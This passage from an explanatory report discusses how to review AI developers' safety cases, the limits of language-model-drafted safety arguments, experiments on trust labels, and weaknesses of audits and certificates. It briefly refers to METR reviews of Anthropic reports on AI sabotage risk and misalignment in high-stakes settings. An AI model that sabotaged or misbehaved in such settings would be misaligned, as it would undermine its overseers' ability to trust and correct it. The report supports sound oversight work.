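The public wording changed the substance of the claim as well as its presentation. A reader sees a definite statement and can't tell how close the estimate was to the threshold. Suppose an estimate is 1.9, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.4. "Below 2" describes the estimate accurately, but there is a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Whenever a developer reports that a result is below a threshold, a reviewer should ask for the estimate, its range and the evidence on both sides.

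Reviewers also need to check what a number measures. Brinsa reports that Anthropic employees, in informal polls, said on average that the company's most capable model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The first figure is the employees' impression of their own productivity, not a measurement of AI's effect on research, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The second includes every cause of faster progress, and METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

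#### What a reader of the review can check

METR had extensive access to private information, but readers can't trace most of its evidence the way Barrett and colleagues traced DeepMind's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

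In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different section of the risk report. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* presents its findings without redactions, but it has the opposite limitation of relying solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can find weaknesses in an argument, but it can't establish whether the developer described its evidence accurately.

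#### Judging clarity, support and truth separately

METR's earlier reviews show why a reviewer should not give a safety report one overall mark. METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* assesses the presentation of the evidence separately from the rigor of the analysis. METR thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but found some of the supporting claims weak.

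METR also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepts the overall conclusion but finds that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. In an updated review, METR (2026) anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, so criticizing the evidence was useful even though METR agreed with the conclusion.

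A reviewer can therefore answer three questions separately:

- Is the report clear?
- Does its evidence support its conclusion?
- Is the conclusion probably true, considering everything the reviewer knows?

If the answer to the second question is no, a decision-maker may still approve the system on other evidence. But they should cite that evidence in the approval, because the same weak argument may appear in the next report for a more dangerous model.

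### Safety arguments written by language models

Clear writing in a safety case may once have been modest evidence that the developer understood its system, since complicated systems are hard to explain clearly otherwise. Language models weaken that evidence, as they weakened the evidence from tailored job applications. They can produce an organized, confident argument for someone who has not done the underlying analysis.

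According to Bloomfield's slides, Britain's nuclear safety principles treat a safety case as a way to show understanding. Struggling to write a case may even help people produce a good one, if the effort forces them to work out how a system could fail. An AI model that removes that effort could improve the document but leave the developer understanding the risks less well.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works that proposed using language models to write safety arguments, find defeaters (reasons to doubt an argument) or translate arguments into formal logic. Only eight described a study of how well this works, and Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had shown that it works.

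Some of the studies tested models on the notation used in safety cases, which the models could have learned from online manuals. Others tested whether models could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one, a model fully identified more than half of the defeaters for 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. But the examples in these studies came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the models may have been repeating their training data. The examples were also much smaller than a real safety case.

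Graydon and Lehman give an example of a fluent answer on the wrong subject. A Google search for safety cases for "PES", which probably means programmable electronic systems, produced an AI summary about personal protective equipment. The summary recommended masks and gloves, though it correctly listed claims, evidence and arguments as parts of a safety case.

The survey predates today's strongest models, which may be much better at this work, but its point about supervision still applies. Checking a model's argument is a different task from writing one, and Graydon and Lehman found that researchers don't know how well people do it. They call for experiments to find out, including tests of whether reviewers notice missing counterevidence. They also argue that models should be at least as effective as relevant alternatives, such as giving people a checklist of common defeaters.

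#### Losing qualifications in translation

Bloomfield had Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form and then back into English. The meaning stayed the same or nearly the same for 249 claims, but changed or was partly lost for the other 36 (13%). In one case, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". In another, the model dropped the explanation that something was necessary for safe operation.

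Translating claims back into English reveals many of these errors, but not all. If the model misinterprets a claim at the start, both translations can contain the same error, so reviewers should also compare important claims with the original source.

#### Using a model to find objections

Models can still help a reviewer. When Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini to find defeaters in the same project report, they identified similar core risks, and each raised some points the other did not. They missed the defeater Bloomfield considered most important but found the general category it belonged to. Bloomfield also warns that long lists of plausible objections can distract reviewers and displace their own thinking. Reviewers would probably do best to write their own list first and then use a model to look for omissions.

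If a developer used a model to draft its safety case, a reviewer can ask the responsible engineers to explain the main argument without consulting the document and to describe what would prove the argument wrong. The reviewer should then check the details, because a fluent explanation can be as misleading as a polished report.

### Testing whether polish misleads reviewers

An experiment on this question would need to include both sound and flawed arguments. Researchers could proceed as follows:

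1. Take short extracts from real safety cases and have specialists confirm that the arguments are sound.
2. Make a flawed version of each, for example by adding a citation that doesn't support its claim or counting near-identical tests as separate evidence.
3. Write every version in a plain and a polished style, and check that the claims, evidence and qualifications are the same in both.
4. Randomly assign the extracts, so that no reviewer sees the same one twice.
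5. Compare how many flaws reviewers find in each style and how many sound arguments they reject.

A study that measured only whether reviewers approve a safety case would need a large sample. If 30% of reviewers would approve a flawed case in plain form and 50% in polished form, researchers would need about 93 reviewers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Few people are qualified to do these reviews, and a full review can take months. Researchers would learn more from each reviewer by using short extracts with several flaws each.

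An organization can use the same materials for training. Barrett and colleagues suggest having new reviewers practice on a small safety case that another team has already assessed, then comparing the results. By giving some trainees a plain version and others a polished one, the organization can also find out whether its reviewers miss more flaws when the writing is polished.

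## What certificates and audit reports show about safety

Few people will trace the evidence in a safety report to its source, but many more will have to decide how much a certificate or the phrase "independently audited" means. Such a mark is good evidence of safety only if unsafe systems rarely get it. Most research on these marks examines how people react to labels or what auditors report, not whether certified AI systems cause less harm.

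### When a mark carries information

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 AI systems are safe, and that all 1,000 developers apply to each of three certifiers. These figures are invented.

| Certifier | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Share of certified systems that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 720 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 97% |
| Lenient | 784 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 81% |
| Paperwork only | 720 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 80% |

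Without a certificate, a buyer would give any of these systems an 80% chance of being safe. The strict certificate raises that estimate to 97%, while the lenient one barely changes it. The paperwork certificate provides no information about safety, even though its issuer rejects 100 applicants, because safe and unsafe developers fill in the forms equally well. A high fee wouldn't make it informative either if both kinds of developer could afford it.

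A missing certificate can also be informative, depending on who applies. If every developer applies to the strict certifier, only 31% of the systems without a certificate are safe. If a random half apply, the figure is 70%, because most of the systems without a certificate never took the test.

A certificate backed by a correct mathematical proof guarantees that the proven statement is true, but that statement may be much narrower than the buyer assumes. For example, a proof that an investment program recommends low-risk portfolios to cautious customers doesn't show that those portfolios will make money. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about "certified robustness", a guarantee that small changes to an input won't change a model's output. They argue that people expect more security from these guarantees than the methods can deliver.

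### Whether labels raise trust

Some experiments have found large effects. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. In the largest, 846 people, nearly all living in the UK, read about fictional AI systems that screened job applicants or recommended music. Some participants saw a "trustworthy AI" label and read that a panel of experts had checked the system. Others read that the system had not received a label. On seven-point scales, the label raised two measures of trust by about 0.8 and 1.0 points and the intention to use the system by about 0.6. Whether the stakes were high or low made no significant difference. Part of the gap may come from participants marking down the unlabeled system because they were told outright that it had no label.

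Labels were more persuasive when they gave more detail. In an earlier experiment with 232 people, de Almeida and colleagues found that a simple label raised trust in the system's competence by 2.1 points, while one that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.6. The list showed which topics the certifier had considered, but not how well the system had done on them.

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested graded labels that resembled traffic lights. The 100 participants reported more trust in fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with better grades, and were willing to pay more for them. They rated products without a label about the same as products with a middling grade, so a company with a poor product could gain by leaving the label off. But in the largest experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, seeing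 a label on one system lowered trust in another that lacked one. People may trust an unlabeled product less only when something draws their attention to the missing label.

Other experiments have found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in AI systems, although trust rose among participants who trusted the issuer. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 practitioners about labels for AI models' performance and energy use. The issuer also mattered to these practitioners, who disagreed about whether a company should be able to certify its own models.

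In *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to let an advisor invest any part of it. One group had a human advisor. The other three groups had an AI advisor with either no certificate, a certificate from the well-known German testing organization TÜV, or a mathematical proof that it worked correctly.

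| AI advisor | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly between the three groups, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Given how much the investments varied, the proof's true effect on the average investment could plausibly range from a decrease of about €3,000 to an increase of about €12,000. This result is also not fully independent of the one from 2024, because Wischnewski worked on both.

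The studies may disagree partly because participants received different explanations of certification. Tausch and colleagues told the certificate group that certification did not ensure that the advisor worked correctly, while de Almeida and colleagues told participants that experts had verified that the system met criteria for trustworthy AI. If the caveat prevented an increase in trust, printing a certificate's limits next to it would be an easy way to prevent overconfidence. To test this, researchers would have to show the same certificate with and without the caveat.

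### What people say and what they do

A person can say they trust a certified system and still refuse to rely on it. Participants in the robo-advisor experiment who reported more trust invested more, but trust explained only about a quarter of the variation in their investments. The investments were also imaginary, so they may not show what people would do with their own money. The other experiments described so far measured mostly opinions and intentions.

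Investment results affected trust much more than certificates did. Tausch and colleagues later told participants that their investments had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year over five years. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher among those told of gains, although the researchers had also told participants that market conditions contributed to the result.

Actual use may have a similar effect. In a study of 644 people who used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations, certification raised trust before use from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. Once people had used the system, its reliability mattered most. A certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one did, but certification also helped people follow an unreliable system's correct advice. These results are less certain than the others because they come from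 OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the study by a company that sells AI services.

Users can learn from experience that a certificate is misleading if the system makes frequent, visible mistakes. Experience helps much less with rare, severe failures, because a system that will eventually cause a disaster may work well for years. Certificates therefore have the most influence on how users judge the risks they are least able to assess themselves.

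### Audits that meet the standard but miss its purpose

*Audit washing* means using an audit to make an inadequate system look trustworthy. This can happen even with an honest auditor if the standard is vague.

In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied audits of software that US forensic laboratories use to estimate how strongly a DNA sample supports the theory that a particular person contributed to it. Each laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases, and a standard published in 2020, ASB 018, sets out what the tests should cover. The researchers examined five public reports, totaling more than 280 pages, on a widely used program called STRmix. They concluded that all five could count as compliant but fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve.

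One problem was that some audits tested the software without the people who operate it. An analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in a sample, and a wrong estimate can make the result wrong. Two laboratories gave the software the true number instead of an analyst's estimate. In a New York audit that did use analysts' estimates, the analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples.

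The New York audit also found cases where the software's results wrongly suggested that a real contributor's DNA was not in the sample. The report said that a trained analyst would notice the problem and run the software again, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts would do so. None of the five audits used the errors it found to set limits on when the software should be used, although that was a main purpose of the standard. Such limits can decide a case because courts have excluded DNA results from samples outside the range that a laboratory had tested.

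The vague wording of ASB 018 made all this possible. The standard often requires laboratories only to "address" or "consider" an issue. It also requires them to evaluate whether their test samples suit the software's intended use, and Jin and colleagues accepted any statement in a report that the samples were suitable. A stricter rule might require a laboratory to run 100 samples with its own analysts' estimates, publish the error rate, and ban the software for any type of sample where the rate exceeds a fixed limit. An outsider could then check whether the laboratory had complied.

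The study shows what the standard allows but did not measure how often laboratories take advantage of it. The researchers chose the most permissive reading of each requirement, and an official assessor might be stricter. Only one of the five reports claimed to comply with ASB 018, and three were written before the standard existed. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve this kind of software. But the standard's permissiveness matters, because at least one federal court has counted compliance as a reason to admit the software's results.

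New York City's Local Law 144 has a related weakness. It requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools, but research that Jin and colleagues review found that companies have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool. If a company has not published an audit, an outsider can't easily tell whether it broke the law or decided that the law didn't apply. Other research suggests that an audit can satisfy the law without fully assessing bias. One group that has conducted these audits, and so has a professional interest in the rules, argues that auditors should be able to verify every requirement without ambiguity.

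### What financial audits can and cannot teach

Financial auditors examine a company's confidential records and publish a conclusion that investors can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Auditors would see confidential information about each company's models, security and decision-making, then report publicly on whether its safety claims were true. Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess, certify or insure AI systems and could benefit if such audits became common.

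Financial audits have a mixed record on fraud. Auditors usually check a sample of transactions and aim for reasonable assurance, not certainty, so a company that forges documents may deceive them. The German payments company Wirecard received clean audit opinions for years before announcing in June 2020 that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Scandals like this show that a clean opinion is weak protection against a company determined to deceive its auditor, but they don't show how often audits fail, and the prospect of an audit may deter some fraud.

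Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to address this problem. Auditors at the lowest level, which the paper describes as the best current practice in January 2026, still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. If certificates stated the level, readers would know whether the auditor had checked the company's account or mostly accepted it.

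#### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to avoid upsetting it. The American energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large consulting fees as well as audit fees. Congress responded to Enron and other scandals by creating a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job at a company they have audited, and they call for research on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

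A company can also shop for a favorable auditor, even if every auditor is honest. In the invented example, an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing with the strict certifier. If its developer tries three equally strict certifiers and publishes only the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to 27%, assuming the results are independent. If every developer did this, the number of certified unsafe systems would rise from 20 to 54. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent shopping. A public register of every audit a company commissions, including unfinished ones, would also let readers see how many auditors the company tried.

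#### When an audit goes out of date

Financial accounts describe a period that has ended, but an AI company may change its model or safeguards soon after an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. Readers could then learn something from a current certificate about the system in use today, rather than only that an earlier version passed.

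### What evaluation reports leave out

Readers can't judge an auditor's independence or access if the report doesn't describe them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to early 2025. Some came from developers and others from outside evaluators, including METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Each report was scored on each type of information, with 0 for leaving it out, 1 for minimal detail and 2 for full detail.

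| Information | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluation covered | 1.25 |
| How the evaluators did it | 1.15 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Only three of the 20 reports described how evaluators were chosen, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these mostly discussed people hired for comparison with the AI model, not the evaluators. Seven reports mentioned the evaluators' access, computing power or time. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. No report explained what would make its results out of date. Reporting varied even within one company, with average scores for Google DeepMind's four documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

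The scores measure openness, not the quality of the evaluation. A report could get full marks for its review process by saying that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why. Many of the documents were also developers' general descriptions of their models, where readers might not expect details of an auditor's contract. A missing detail therefore doesn't prove there was a problem, but without it readers can't rule one out.

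Of the 21 official rules and company policies that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, only eight called for disclosures about the integrity of the process, and only two for disclosures about auditors' access and resources. In interviews, experts said that people currently judge evaluators mostly by reputation and impressions of their work. They also said that policymakers often read the reports only for their main points, which means many may never reach the section on limitations.

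### Reading a certificate or audit report

A reader can learn more from a mark by finding the answers to six questions, in the report itself or by asking the developer.

1. What did the auditor examine? The answer should name the version of the system, the harms covered, and any tools, safeguards and human operators included in the tests. A certificate for a company's procedures doesn't cover how its model behaves.
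2. What access did the auditor have? An auditor who could only send prompts for two weeks may have missed problems that internal records or longer testing would reveal.
3. Who chose and paid the auditor? The reader should also know whether the company tried other auditors first, and whether it could stop publication.
4. What result would have counted as a failure? The auditor should have decided this before testing. If other systems have failed, it helps to know whether they were dangerous or only had incomplete forms.
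5. What was withheld? The company may have kept information from the auditor or removed it from the public version, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence.
6. When does the conclusion expire? The answer should include the changes that would require a new audit.

Knowing what the certifier checked matters most when a label is general. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) found that labels could ease people's worries about privacy and data protection, but were less suited to worries about a model's performance. A buyer who sees "trustworthy AI" on a medical product might assume that it gives accurate advice, even if the certifier checked only how it stores patient data.

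It can help to rewrite the mark as a full sentence. For a fictional chatbot, "independently audited for safety" might become:

> In March, a firm chosen and paid by the developer spent two weeks testing whether version 3 would help users carry out cyberattacks. The firm had no access to the model's internal workings, and no failure threshold was set in advance.

A hospital choosing a chatbot for patients would learn almost nothing from this audit about the risk of dangerous medical advice. A company worried about cyberattacks would learn more, but it should still ask what the firm found and whether the developer has changed the model since March. If the developer doesn't supply enough information to write such a sentence, the buyer should treat the mark like the paperwork certificate and not change their estimate of the system's safety.
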